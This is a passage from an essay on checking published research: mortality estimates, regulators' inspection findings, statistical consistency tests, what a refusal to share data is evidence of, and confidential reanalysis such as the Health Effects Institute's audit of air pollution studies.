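Definitions can also make two sources appear to agree. Rawaf (2013), in *The 2003 Iraq War and Avoidable Death Toll*, reports that Hagopian's team, which included Burnham, attributed close to half a million deaths to the war. This estimate is of excess deaths, including non-violent ones, and covers five more years than Burnham's survey, so its closeness to that survey's 670,000 is misleading. For violent deaths up to mid-2006, the Hagopian survey gives about a sixth of Burnham's figure.

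Supporters of a high estimate can point out that reporters miss killings, and that a household may break up after a death, leaving nobody to interview. The Family Health Survey team estimated that families had reported only 62 percent of deaths, so it multiplied its figure by 1.6, although it warned that the method assumes a stable population, which Iraq did not have. Its interviewers also could not safely visit 115 of the 1,086 planned clusters, so the team estimated deaths there using ratios from Iraq Body Count, as *Iraq War mortality estimates* explains. The two adjustments roughly doubled the total, and Spagat thinks they were too large. Using Iraq Body Count's ratios also made the survey partly dependent on it, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, doubling the adjusted figure again would give 300,000, less than half of Burnham's.

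Death certificates offer another comparison, because the office that issues a certificate should keep a record of it. In Hagopian's household survey, deaths backed by certificates account for about 140,000 of an estimated 200,000 violent deaths up to June 2011. If the same share of 670,000 deaths had certificates, the issuing offices should have records of about 470,000. A checker could ask the offices for their totals. A large shortfall could mean that offices had lost records or never sent them to the capital, or that the deaths had not happened. Tracing a sample of the certificates would help to tell these explanations apart.

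A checker could also try to match the few hundred violent deaths behind Burnham's estimate with press reports and morgue registers. Matching them would require the month and neighbourhood of each death, but not the family's address, and would give the survey's equivalent of *m*.

In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose essential facts about his methods. Its president criticized researchers who "refuse to answer even basic questions about how their research was conducted". Critics argued that the interviewers had started from main streets when choosing houses, and that violence was probably more common there. Without a full account of the procedure, no one could tell how much this mattered.

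Johns Hopkins suspended Burnham because the project had collected information that identified the people interviewed, after he had obtained a light ethics review by promising not to collect it. That information could endanger families, but without something like it nobody could go back and confirm an interview. Spagat also cites evidence that some of the data were fabricated. The university did not investigate that evidence, so fabrication remains an allegation.

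In the survey's defence, its team released some of the data. Spagat cites a 2007 report in *Science* headed "Iraq mortality study authors release data, but only to some", and he had enough data on each cluster to calculate his own interval. He also mentions a recent review of Iraqi health data that praises the survey. The team had good reason to keep the families' addresses secret. But the survey's estimate is very probably several times too high, given how far it is from the figures in sources that used three different methods. The cause of the error is still uncertain.

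### Inspection findings missing from the journals

Sometimes a regulator has already compared a published result with the original records, found serious faults, and not told the journal. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit clinical trial sites for several days and may compare patients' notes with the data the site sent to the trial's sponsor. In 2013 they gave their worst rating, "official action indicated", to about 2 percent of 644 inspections.

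For *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Seife (2015) collected documents on 421 inspections with that rating and could link specific violations to 57 published trials. The agency had cited researchers for falsification or submitting false information in 22 of these trials, and for inadequate or inaccurate records in 35. The trials had produced 78 articles, of which 3 mentioned the problems. Seife found no later correction, retraction or expression of concern that acknowledged them. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the omissions, because researchers usually receive a list of the problems within a day of an inspection, and for 59 of the articles the inspection had ended at least six months before publication.

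Some published articles omitted serious problems with their trials. The FDA judged an entire trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban unreliable after 8 of 16 inspections received the worst rating and inspectors found discarded medical records and evidence of falsification. The published article mentions none of this. In a cancer trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's failing kidneys and liver. The first dose of chemotherapy killed the patient, and the researcher went to prison. No article from that trial mentions the fraud or the cause of death.

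European records show a similar pattern. Terré, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, reviewed 285 public assessment reports on drugs that the European Medicines Agency had refused or whose makers had withdrawn their applications. Of the 61 publications from inspected studies, one mentioned the inspection findings, saying that the authors had excluded a site "due to quality issues", and none had a correction or retraction related to an inspection. For 26 of the publications, the agency's reports cast doubt on the reliability of the data.

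Problems that inspectors find at a few trial sites may or may not change the result. In a trial of the osteoporosis drug abaloparatide, inspectors recommended excluding two Czech sites. Excluding them reduced the number of participants from 2,463 to 2,070, and the remaining data no longer established that the drug prevented fractures outside the spine. In a trial of daprodustat, a drug for anaemia, removing 88 patients from three sites suspected of fraud made no meaningful difference. Journal readers can't tell whether such problems affected a result unless someone reports the inspection and the revised analysis.

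Neither study shows how common such problems are in medical research as a whole. Terré and colleagues chose rejected and withdrawn drugs because they expected more faults there. Seife could use only trials he could identify. His documents mention about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out the identifying details of most of them. The redactions prevented readers from matching the FDA's records to the publications, just as the researchers in the spill example prevented the state from matching theirs. Terré and colleagues asked the European agency for its full inspection reports in December 2024 and had received no answer nine months later.

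Doshi and Godlee (2017), in *The wider role of regulatory scientists*, propose that regulators write to journal editors, privately if necessary. They consider the reasons against doing so inadequate, namely that regulators' job is to decide about drugs, that they have no formal role in publishing, and that sponsors' data may be commercially confidential. Doshi and Godlee knew of only three occasions when regulatory scientists had intervened over a published article. They note that by 2009 the US government had stockpiled more than $1 billion worth of the flu drug oseltamivir on the assumption that it reduced complications, although the FDA had told the manufacturer nine years earlier that substantial evidence did not support this claim.

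Confidentiality is a particularly poor excuse for not alerting the journal when the regulator has already published its finding in a report, because sending the journal that report reveals nothing new. Authors and sponsors are better placed to submit a correction, but they also have the most to lose from it.

### Tests that need only the published figures

Some errors are visible without any outside record. European inspectors examined a trial of a children's flu vaccine in which 1,114 of 4,702 children, nearly 24 percent, had a flu-like illness. Staff at one site had reported none among 152 vaccinated children. If each child had the same independent chance of falling ill, the probability of this would be about 2 in a billion billion. The chances weren't really independent, because children at one site share the same local outbreak or lack of one. But an illness that common is still unlikely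 to miss every child at a site for months. Either the staff had failed to record illnesses or something worse had happened, and the figures aren't enough to tell which.

GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, uses simple arithmetic to check whether a reported average is possible for the reported number of people. Suppose 28 people each give a whole-number answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of 28 answers can average 5.19. Either the reported average or the reported number of people is wrong.

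The explanation may be innocent. If one person skipped the question, 27 answers adding up to 140 would average 5.19. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, says a failed test probably reflects carelessness and only rarely dishonesty. A checker should ask how many people answered each question before suspecting anyone of dishonesty.

GRIM works best on small groups. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a made-up average has a 72 percent chance of failing. With 80 people the chance drops to 20 percent, and with 100 or more every average to two decimal places is possible. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied the test to four papers from a Cornell University food laboratory, gives the same limit. Averaging several questions per person also weakens the test. If each of the 28 people answers four questions, there are 112 answers and any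 average will pass.

The test can flag a large share of papers. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review of animal studies, found potential inconsistencies in 7 of the 11 studies it could test. Removing those studies did not materially change the combined result. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* looked for a different kind of error by comparing reported p-values with the test statistics printed beside them. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Of 16,695 articles, 49.6 percent contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9 percent a gross one. Because inconsistencies are so common, a single one is weak evidence of fraud.

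SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) is a program that tries to rebuild the data. It starts with whole numbers that have the published average, then raises some and lowers others, keeping the average fixed, until the spread also matches. Repeating this from different starting points gives datasets that could have produced the published figures, and a person then judges whether they make sense.

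Suppose a paper reports that 20 patients rated their pain from 0 to 10, with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3.66. The only ratings that fit are seventeen zeros and three tens. If the paper also states that the researchers excluded anyone with pain above 8, it contradicts itself. With less extreme figures, SPRITE usually finds many plausible datasets, so the checker learns little.

The width of a confidence interval can also reveal a contradiction. When researchers compare death rates between two groups of similar size, the standard error (on a logarithmic scale) is at least about 2 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. An interval from 1.1 to 2.0 for the ratio of the two rates would need about 170 deaths, so a paper that reports such an interval from 64 deaths contains an error. Watson and colleagues made this kind of objection to the *Lancet* paper, whose interval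 for Australia would have required about twice as many deaths as it reported. They also noted how little the patients' characteristics varied between continents.

A team's results may conflict with each other. The polling firm ORB estimated that the Iraq war had killed about a million people by August 2007. Spagat recounts that this survey asked about deaths in the household, while ORB's polls before and after it asked about deaths in the whole family, including relatives living elsewhere. The share of people reporting a death should therefore have been lower in the household survey. It fell to a fifth of its earlier level in the south, but rose in the four central governorates that accounted for about 80 percent of the estimated deaths.

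*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) combines many such tests into a list of up to 21 checks for people who review medical trials. Reviewers look for retractions, ask whether the trial could have recruited patients as fast as reported, search for copied text and images, and test the results for impossible or contradictory values. They then record no, some or serious concerns about the trial, and leave trials with serious concerns out of their review. The 40 people who tested a draft took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 37 of them thought their judgements were reasonable.

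That shows people can use the checklist, but it doesn't show that the checklist catches false trials. Measuring its accuracy is difficult because nobody has a definitive list of false trials. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions to judge its accuracy, since journals leave many bad papers in place. They also say that the tool is not a test for fraud, because an honest mistake can ruin a trial just as thoroughly. To show the harm of ignoring the problem, they cite a study of 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials. Removing those trials changed the direction of the effect in just over 8 percent of the combined analyses.

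A careful forger can pass nearly all of these tests. GRIM can catch someone who makes up an average, but not someone who makes up 28 individual answers and has a computer average them. The p-values will also be correct, and SPRITE may find an ordinary dataset, possibly the forger's own. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that forgers could use their checklist to produce more convincing fakes, but expect it to expose and deter many more than it helps. Passing shows only that the published figures could have come from some set of data. After the *Lancet* correction, Surgisphere's patient numbers for Asia and Australia still added up to 8,164, but the seven Australian hospitals had never heard of the company.

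## What a refusal to disclose is evidence of

Economists have an argument for treating a refusal to share data as an admission of wrongdoing, but it depends on conditions that seldom hold in research. The inference is still tempting after the Surgisphere affair.

### Why silence can be bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer does. The salesman can withhold facts but can't state false ones, because a demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law would expose him. Milgrom proves that a sensible buyer will assume the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best to tell everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

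Suppose ten salesmen have products of quality 1 to 10, one of each. If they all keep quiet, the buyer expects the average, 5.5, so the salesmen with 6 or more gain by proving their quality. The buyer then knows that the remaining products are 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so the owners of 4 and 5 come forward. That leaves an average of 2, so the owner of 3 comes forward, and then the owner of 2. Only the salesman with the worst product is still silent, and the buyer knows what he is selling. Economists call this unravelling.

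Unravelling in research would leave only the team with the worst data withholding them, but it requires that disclosure imposes no burden and that the audience knows the information exists, can verify what it receives, and is sceptical enough about silence.

Sharing data usually burdens a team, which may have to write a codebook, remove names, ask participants for permission or give up its lead over competitors. If proving quality costs each salesman the equivalent of two points, unravelling stops with the five worst products still unproven. The buyer then expects a silent salesman's product to be a 3 rather than a 1, so silence is still a bad sign, but a much weaker one.

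Disclosed data also need verifying, because a spreadsheet does not prove that the patients in it exist. In Milgrom's model the salesman cannot lie, but a dishonest researcher can look cooperative by handing over invented data.

Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he calls this assumption extreme. Suppose there are twenty salesmen, of whom ten have tested their products and found qualities of 1 to 10. The other ten have products just as good on average but have never tested them, and the buyer can't tell who has tested. The testers who found 1 to 4 can now hide among those with nothing to report, even if the buyer is perfectly rational. The fourteen products with no reported result have an average quality of about 4.6, so the owner of a 4 gains by keeping quiet and the owner of a 5 gains by speaking.

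In another version of the model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Someone reading a conference abstract with room for three results has reason to make a similar assumption about the results left out, although leaving them out is normal.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested scepticism about non-disclosure with a game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the players who withheld information had, on average, accurately predicted this lack of suspicion. Readers of research seldom get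 such feedback, because they rarely find out what the withheld data contained.

### Bayer's unknown study

In September 2006 an FDA advisory committee met to review aprotinin, a drug that Bayer sold as Trasylol to reduce bleeding in surgery. Two observational studies published earlier that year had raised concerns about its safety. Bayer had data from a large study of its own, in which patients on aprotinin died more often and had substantially more kidney damage than patients on other treatments. According to Pallarito's *Dispute highlights pitfalls in drug review process*, neither Bayer nor its contractor told the FDA about this study before the meeting. The committee concluded that the drug's label needed no changes.

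The committee could not infer anything from Bayer's silence, because a company with no unpublished study would have been just as silent. Bayer later said that it regretted the error, gave the FDA a preliminary report and suspended the two employees who had received it. It was unclear at the time whether anyone had hidden the study deliberately. One committee member, Steven Findlay, said that doing so willfully would make no sense.

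Findlay also called for a full registry of clinical trials, which would let regulators see which results were overdue. But Bayer's study was observational, so a registry limited to trials would have missed it. Regulators could instead require a company to sign a list of every study it has started on a drug, published or not. A company hiding a study would then have to lie or refuse to sign, and the regulator would at least notice a refusal.

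The same committee also faced a dispute over data that everyone knew about. Dennis Mangano, who ran a research foundation in California, had led one of the two published studies. FDA officials said he had insisted on being present while they analysed his data, limited the analyses they could run, and required them to rule on his conclusions as well as his methods. They decided these terms made an independent evaluation impossible. Mangano replied that he had dropped his requests as the meeting approached and offered the data without conditions, but that the FDA had told him a review was unnecessary.

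If the committee had taken Mangano's conditions as a sign that his study was unreliable, it would have worried less about aprotinin, even though Bayer had data the committee hadn't seen that also pointed towards harm. The committee's chairman, William Hiatt, later wrote that it was impossible to judge the drug's safety "either for or against". His verdict amounts to "unverified", which seems right given the evidence the committee had.

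### How much a refusal should change an estimate

To interpret a team's refusal of a check, the checker needs to know how often reliable and unreliable teams refuse that kind of check. If both refuse equally often, the refusal is not evidence of whether the team is reliable.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 published results are unreliable because of fraud or serious error, and someone asks each team to release its raw data to the public. Of the teams with unreliable results, 90 percent refuse. Of the teams with sound results, 60 percent refuse, mostly for reasons such as privacy. The refusals then come from 90 teams with unreliable results and 540 with sound ones. A refusal therefore raises the probability that a team's result is unreliable from 10 percent to about 14 percent (90 in 630).

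Now suppose the request is for a confidential check by a qualified person who will publish only a verdict. Sound teams have much less reason to object, so perhaps only 10 percent of them refuse. The refusals then come from 90 unreliable teams and 90 sound ones, so the chance that a refusing team is unreliable rises to 50 percent.

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for research as a whole. A third case, in which a confidential check is expensive or legally difficult, shows how heavily the result depends on how often sound teams refuse.

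| Request | Unreliable teams refusing | Sound teams refusing | Chance of unreliability after a refusal | After an agreement, before the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Confidential check | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Confidential check with serious obstacles | 90% | 30% | 25% | 2% |

If a team refuses a confidential check and also refuses to publish its data, a checker shouldn't give both refusals full weight. Hardly any team that rejects a confidential check would agree to publish, so the refusal to publish adds almost no evidence.

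Krancer's request to the Duke team was closer to the third case than the second, because the researchers would probably have needed the homeowners' permission to comply. The team's offer of a joint evaluation counts only slightly in its favour, because it would not have let anyone confirm that the wells existed.

The checker should describe a result as unverified, not refuted, even if it has a 50 percent chance of being unreliable. That chance may justify delaying a decision or paying for a replication.

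### What happened when people asked

In *Willingness to Share Research Data*, Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011) looked for a link between withheld data and errors in 49 papers from two major psychology journals. Wicherts and other colleagues had asked the authors for their data in 2005. All the authors had signed a statement agreeing to share data for such checks, but only 21 did. Thirteen never answered, three said the data were lost or they had no time, and twelve promised to send the data later but still had not six years later.

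The three researchers then recalculated 1,148 p-values from the statistics printed beside them. In seven papers, at least one result that the authors had called significant turned out not to be. All seven came from the 28 teams that had not shared their data. Knowing that a team had not shared thus raises the estimated chance of such an error from 14 percent (7 of 49) to 25 percent (7 of 28). Fear of exposure could explain this, but Wicherts and his co-authors note that people who manage their data carefully may both make fewer errors and find it easier to share.

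The link looks weaker in newer work. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023) reran the 2011 analysis in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* and got the same results. They then examined 286 psychology papers from 2012 whose authors had received similar requests. Errors that changed a result's significance appeared in 14 of the 178 papers without shared data (7.9 percent) and 7 of the 108 with shared data (6.5 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. They tested the link in 36 ways and found no significant result.

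The two samples came from different journals, and Claesen and colleagues used a program that, in an earlier comparison, had detected only about two-thirds of the results Wicherts's team extracted by hand. Both studies also counted only errors visible in the published paper, so neither shows how often withheld data conceal the worst problems. Still, the larger study gives little reason to suspect an author who ignores a stranger's emailed request for data.

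Researchers also very often ignore emails asking for data. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, asked for data from 1,792 papers whose authors had stated in print that they were willing to share. Only 254 replied and 123, or 6.8 percent of those asked, supplied the data, according to the figures quoted in Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?*. When so few share, a refusal is only weak evidence that a paper is unreliable, though these figures don't show how many of the papers were. Suppose 100 papers in 1,000 are unreliable and about 930 teams fail to share. Even if every team with an unreliable paper is among the 930, the chance that any given one of them has an unreliable paper is only about 11 percent.

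Authors respond differently to a request for data when they want something from the person asking. For nine months in 2023 and 2024, the journal *Anaesthesia* asked for the individual patient data behind every randomised trial it sent for peer review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that the journal received the data for 59 of 68 manuscripts, or 87 percent. Six teams told the journal, without further prompting, that they had found their own errors. Of the nine teams that sent nothing, one cited ethical concerns, one wanted the paper accepted first and one withdrew its manuscript.

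When so few teams refuse, a refusal could be far more informative. With the same 100 unreliable papers in 1,000, about 130 teams would refuse. If these included every team with an unreliable paper, a paper whose team refused would have about a 76 percent chance of being unreliable. The true figure is probably much lower, because teams with unreliable papers often send data. Bramley did not check whether the data were genuine, and some authors with poor data may have avoided a journal known for asking.

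Trials submitted to the same journal in an earlier period provide evidence that unreliable teams comply with requests for data. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, assessed 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 (44 percent) of the 153 trials for which he had individual patient data, and in 6 (2 percent) of the other 373. He judged 40 of the 153 and 3 of the 373 to be fatally flawed, and called these "zombie" trials.

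By Carlisle's count, he had asked for data on only the 153 trials, so the 373 teams had not refused. His results also do not show that sharing data goes with fraud, because at first he asked when something about a trial made him suspicious. From early 2019 the journal asked for data on all trials from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. Requests became far more common and suspicion played a smaller part, but he still found false data in 59 of 137 trials, or 43 percent. The selection was still not random, and he judged the trials himself, knowing where each came from. He also counted calculation errors and data that the authors did not know were wrong as "false".

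The comparison mainly shows how much a checker misses without the raw data. Some of the 373 trials must have contained similar faults that Carlisle could not see. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, likewise found that spotting a problematic trial often depends on individual patient data. Even those data aren't always enough. Carlisle spent hours editing two flawed trials before he noticed anything wrong, and in one of them he missed repeated sequences of numbers until the fourth revision. That trial's authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

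*No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) reports what happened when the editor of *Molecular Brain* asked for raw data. Miyakawa handled 180 manuscripts and requested the data behind 41. Authors withdrew 21 of these without providing any. They resubmitted the other 20, and he rejected 19 because the data were insufficient. In 7 cases, the data did not match the results. He suspects that some of the missing data never existed.

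Miyakawa may be right, but we can't tell from the withdrawals how often. He asked for data only when results looked "too beautiful to be true", so his 41 manuscripts were unusually likely to have problems, and he has no comparison group of ordinary ones. He also asked for exact p-values and statistical corrections, which may have put off some authors. Others could send their paper to a less demanding journal. Fourteen of the 40 failed manuscripts did appear elsewhere, 12 of them in journals that required or recommended sharing raw data on request. When he asked for the data behind those 12 papers, ten research groups did not reply, one sent a fraction and one declined. The seven mismatches are better evidence of unreliability than all the withdrawals, because in those cases Miyakawa saw the data.

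### Missing evidence in court and in misconduct cases

When a party fails to produce evidence, courts sometimes infer that the evidence is unfavorable to that party. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The goldsmith did not produce the stones in court. The judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless he produced them, and to set the damages accordingly.

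The inference was fair because nearly all the conditions for unravelling held. The empty setting proved that there had been stones, the goldsmith's shop had taken them, and showing them would have hurt the goldsmith only if they were valuable. Courts are more careful when records may have been lost by accident. In US federal civil cases, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them, and carelessness is not enough. American courts also generally draw no adverse inference from a party's use of lawyer-client privilege, since the privilege would give little protection if using it counted as an admission.

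A similar rule, in part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to researchers funded by the US Public Health Service who are accused of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Department of Health and Human Services revised part 93 in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations* explains that institutions must follow the revised rule for allegations they receive from 1 January 2026, and may apply it to earlier ones if the accused researcher agrees in writing.

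Under the old rule, missing records counted as evidence of misconduct if the institution showed that the researcher had intentionally, knowingly or recklessly destroyed them, failed to keep them or failed to produce them in time. Under the narrower new rule, failure to provide records is evidence of misconduct when the researcher claims to have them but refuses to hand them over, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. Hinckley Allen's *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations* explains that destroying records also counts, but only if the institution shows that the researcher more likely than not did so intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations.

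A researcher who says she has the notebooks but refuses to show them has supplied evidence against herself. So has one who wipes a hard drive the day after hearing of the complaint, if the institution can prove it. But a researcher who says the drive failed three years ago fits neither description, even if she is lying. Bloomberg Law calls this an apparent escape clause for people who do not cooperate in good faith.

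Honest researchers often lose data, which is a good reason to tolerate that gap. Wicherts and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a third of 192 Dutch psychologists said they archived their data, and most of those just kept them on a computer, a disc or a shelf. Treating every lost file as evidence of fraud would put many careless but honest people under suspicion.

Even when the rule allows the inference, a refusal is only evidence, and the institution still has to show that misconduct is more likely than not. In the illustration above, refusing a confidential check raised the chance of unreliability to exactly 50 percent, just short of that standard. The chance of misconduct would be lower still, because many unreliable results are honest mistakes. An institution would normally start from a higher figure than 10 percent, since someone has made a specific allegation, but that allegation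 would need to rest on more than the refusal.

Journals can avoid much of this difficulty by collecting the data before publication, when authors have the most reason to cooperate and can least credibly say they have lost the data. Miyakawa announced that, from March 2020, *Molecular Brain* would require authors to deposit the data behind their conclusions before publication, unless they could give the editors an ethical or legal reason not to.

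## Confidential review by an independent party

A team that cannot publish its data can still show them to a reviewer whom both sides trust. The reviewer inspects the data confidentially and publishes only conclusions. Everyone else has to trust those conclusions, so the terms of the review matter as much as the reviewer's skill. Problems with the terms hampered attempts to review both the Surgisphere database and Dennis Mangano's aprotinin study.

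### What makes a reviewer credible

If the team chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient, because the team may not hire them again after a harsh report. (An outside assessor working within an AI company can face the same temptation.) Letting the critics choose isn't much better, since they may pick someone who has already condemned the study. Both sides should agree on the reviewer, and the fee should be the same whatever the verdict.

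The reviewer also needs the whole dataset and the freedom to analyse it. A team that selects the files can leave out the bad ones, and a reviewer who may only look at a screen in the team's office can't try a different model. A working copy on a secured computer solves this, provided the reviewer returns or destroys it afterwards. The report can then describe every method and any result that doesn't identify a participant.

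The team must agree to publish the reviewer's verdict before anyone knows what it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are unreliable, and a reviewer passes all the sound results and a fifth of the unreliable ones. If each team gets one review and the reviewer always publishes the verdict, 920 results pass, and about 2 percent of those are unreliable. Suppose instead that each team can hire up to three reviewers in secret and publish only a favourable report. If the reviewers err independently, an unreliable result has a 49 percent chance of passing at least once, and about 5 percent of the results with a favourable report are unreliable.

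For source verification, the reviewer must also have access to a sample of the original records, or to the people and places they describe.

### The air pollution reanalysis

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) documents a review that came close to meeting these conditions. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after adjustment for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. A second team used a much larger American Cancer Society survey and in 1995 reported a 17 percent difference in death rates between the cities with the most and the least fine-particle pollution (particles less than 2.5 micrometres across). That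 figure came from about 295,000 people in 50 cities.

In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these studies to set the first national limits for fine particles. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted the data opened to other analysts, and the agency passed the request on to Harvard and the Cancer Society. Some who wanted the data argued that data collected with federal money should be public. Others replied that the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and that the researchers and their institutions had intellectual property rights in the data. Harvard did not treat the promise as a reason to refuse a confidential review.

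In April 1997 James Ware, a dean at Harvard's school of public health, asked the Health Effects Institute to organise a reanalysis and offered it the data. The Cancer Society then asked to join. Harvard had therefore proposed the reviewer of its own work, which is a weakness. But the institute typically got half its money from the EPA, which wanted to use the studies, and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines, so neither side could easily accuse it of working for the other.

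The institute's board appointed a nine-member panel to oversee a reanalysis by an outside team. The board excluded anyone who had been affiliated with either study, but did not automatically exclude people with public opinions about the new limits. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. A separate advisory board included people from Mobil, General Motors, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel considered their expertise and their ties to Harvard or to campaigns over the limits, and chose a mainly Canadian group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The work took two years and cost $899,046.

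All parties signed a memorandum in March 1998. Krewski's team got the original data but had to keep them in a dedicated secure computing facility and afterwards return or dispose of them as agreed. Neither the team nor the institute could knowingly pass them to anyone else without the original researchers' written consent. The institute committed to publishing all the methods and results. The original researchers answered questions and could comment in print on the findings, but they took no part in the reanalysis. In April 1998, before the work began, the institute presented the analysis plan at a conference and invited public comment.

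### Tracing the records

A team of auditors under Kristin Hoover compared the data files with their sources. For each study, they drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates. Even if only 1 percent of records were faulty, a sample of 250 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them.

At Harvard the auditors spent two weeks with records that included names, addresses and Social Security numbers. They linked these to the anonymous file used in the analysis and took away no notes that identified anyone. Two of the 250 death certificates were missing. The other 248 belonged to people in the study, confirming that those participants were real and had died. If more than about 1.2 percent of the certificates on file had been false, the auditors would probably have found at least one false certificate in their sample.

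The auditors also found a programming error that had cut short the follow-up of some participants. It had removed about 1 percent of the total observation time, mostly in Portage and Topeka, where the air was cleaner. Correcting it generally raised the estimated risk from pollution, presumably because the missing time had made death rates in the cleaner cities look too high.

The Cancer Society's records were in worse condition. The society had microfilmed its questionnaires and death certificates, destroyed the paper originals, and lost its follow-up records when it moved from New York to Atlanta. Eight of the 250 certificates were missing, and one of the other 242 belonged to the wrong person. To check who was still alive, the auditors used the National Death Index, Social Security records and a later survey, and found no discrepancies. Two programming errors, which the society had already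 noticed, had excluded 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. Including them slightly increased the estimated risk.

The pollution readings were harder to verify. Harvard's original database no longer existed, so the auditors used a file that the researchers had reconstructed, and could trace only some of it back to the original measurements. The Cancer Society study had taken its readings from many outside sources and had no raw pollution data. Krewski's team built a replacement from EPA databases. Using the same 50 cities, they found a 14 percent higher death rate in the most polluted, compared with 18 percent in the original study. Adding 13 cities lowered the figure to 12 percent. The institute called these "essentially the same results". They are somewhat lower, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the association.

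### What the other models showed

Krewski's team first repeated the original analyses and then changed them. The figures below, given with 95 percent intervals, are ratios of the death rate in the city with the most fine-particle pollution to the rate in the city with the least. A ratio of 1.26 means the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city.

| Analysis | Six Cities | Cancer Society |
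|---|---|---|
| Original researchers | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| Krewski's team, same method | 1.28 (1.10–1.48) | 1.18 (1.10–1.27) |
| Adjusted only for age, sex and, in the Cancer Society study, race | 1.33 (1.14–1.54) | 1.27 (1.18–1.37) |
| Adjusted for many more personal factors | 1.27 (1.09–1.49) | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| People who had not finished high school | 1.45 (1.13–1.85) | 1.35 (1.17–1.56) |
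| People with education beyond high school | 0.97 (0.71–1.34) | 1.06 (0.95–1.17) |

Critics had suspected that smoking, inactivity or dirty jobs explained the extra deaths. The team added more detail on smoking, drinking, weight and marriage, and scored each person's occupation for dirtiness from 0 to 6. These changes made little difference to the ratio for all deaths. However, the auditors found errors in more than 15 percent of the Cancer Society's job codes, so the test for occupation was weak.

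The difference by education was new, and nobody could fully explain it. It also means the study may have underestimated the national risk, because the Cancer Society's volunteers had recruited friends, relatives and neighbours, who were better educated than the average American.

Other analyses gave the critics more support. In the Six Cities study, the ratio dropped from 1.31 to 1.16 when the team let particle levels change over the years instead of using one average per city. Sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, mattered even more in the Cancer Society data. In a model that allowed for unexplained differences between cities, adding the gas reduced the ratio for fine particles from 1.29 to 1.14, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.32. That interval includes 1, so the particles might have had no effect. Sulphur dioxide was still associated with deaths after the team adjusted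 for particles.

Neighbouring cities tend to share weather, industries and incomes as well as dirty air, so 50 cities provide less independent evidence than 50 unrelated ones would. With similarities within regions taken into account, the ratio was 1.16 for fine particles alone and 1.11 with sulphur dioxide added, and both intervals included 1.

Krewski's team concluded that the deaths might be due to more than one component of city air. A second panel, chaired by Millicent Higgins of the University of Michigan, reviewed the team's work and agreed. It warned that adjusting for region could remove part of a real effect, because fine particles spread over whole regions while sulphur dioxide stays closer to its source. It also criticised the original Six Cities analysis for fitting a regression to only six pollution values, and said no single epidemiological study could establish that pollution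 caused the deaths.

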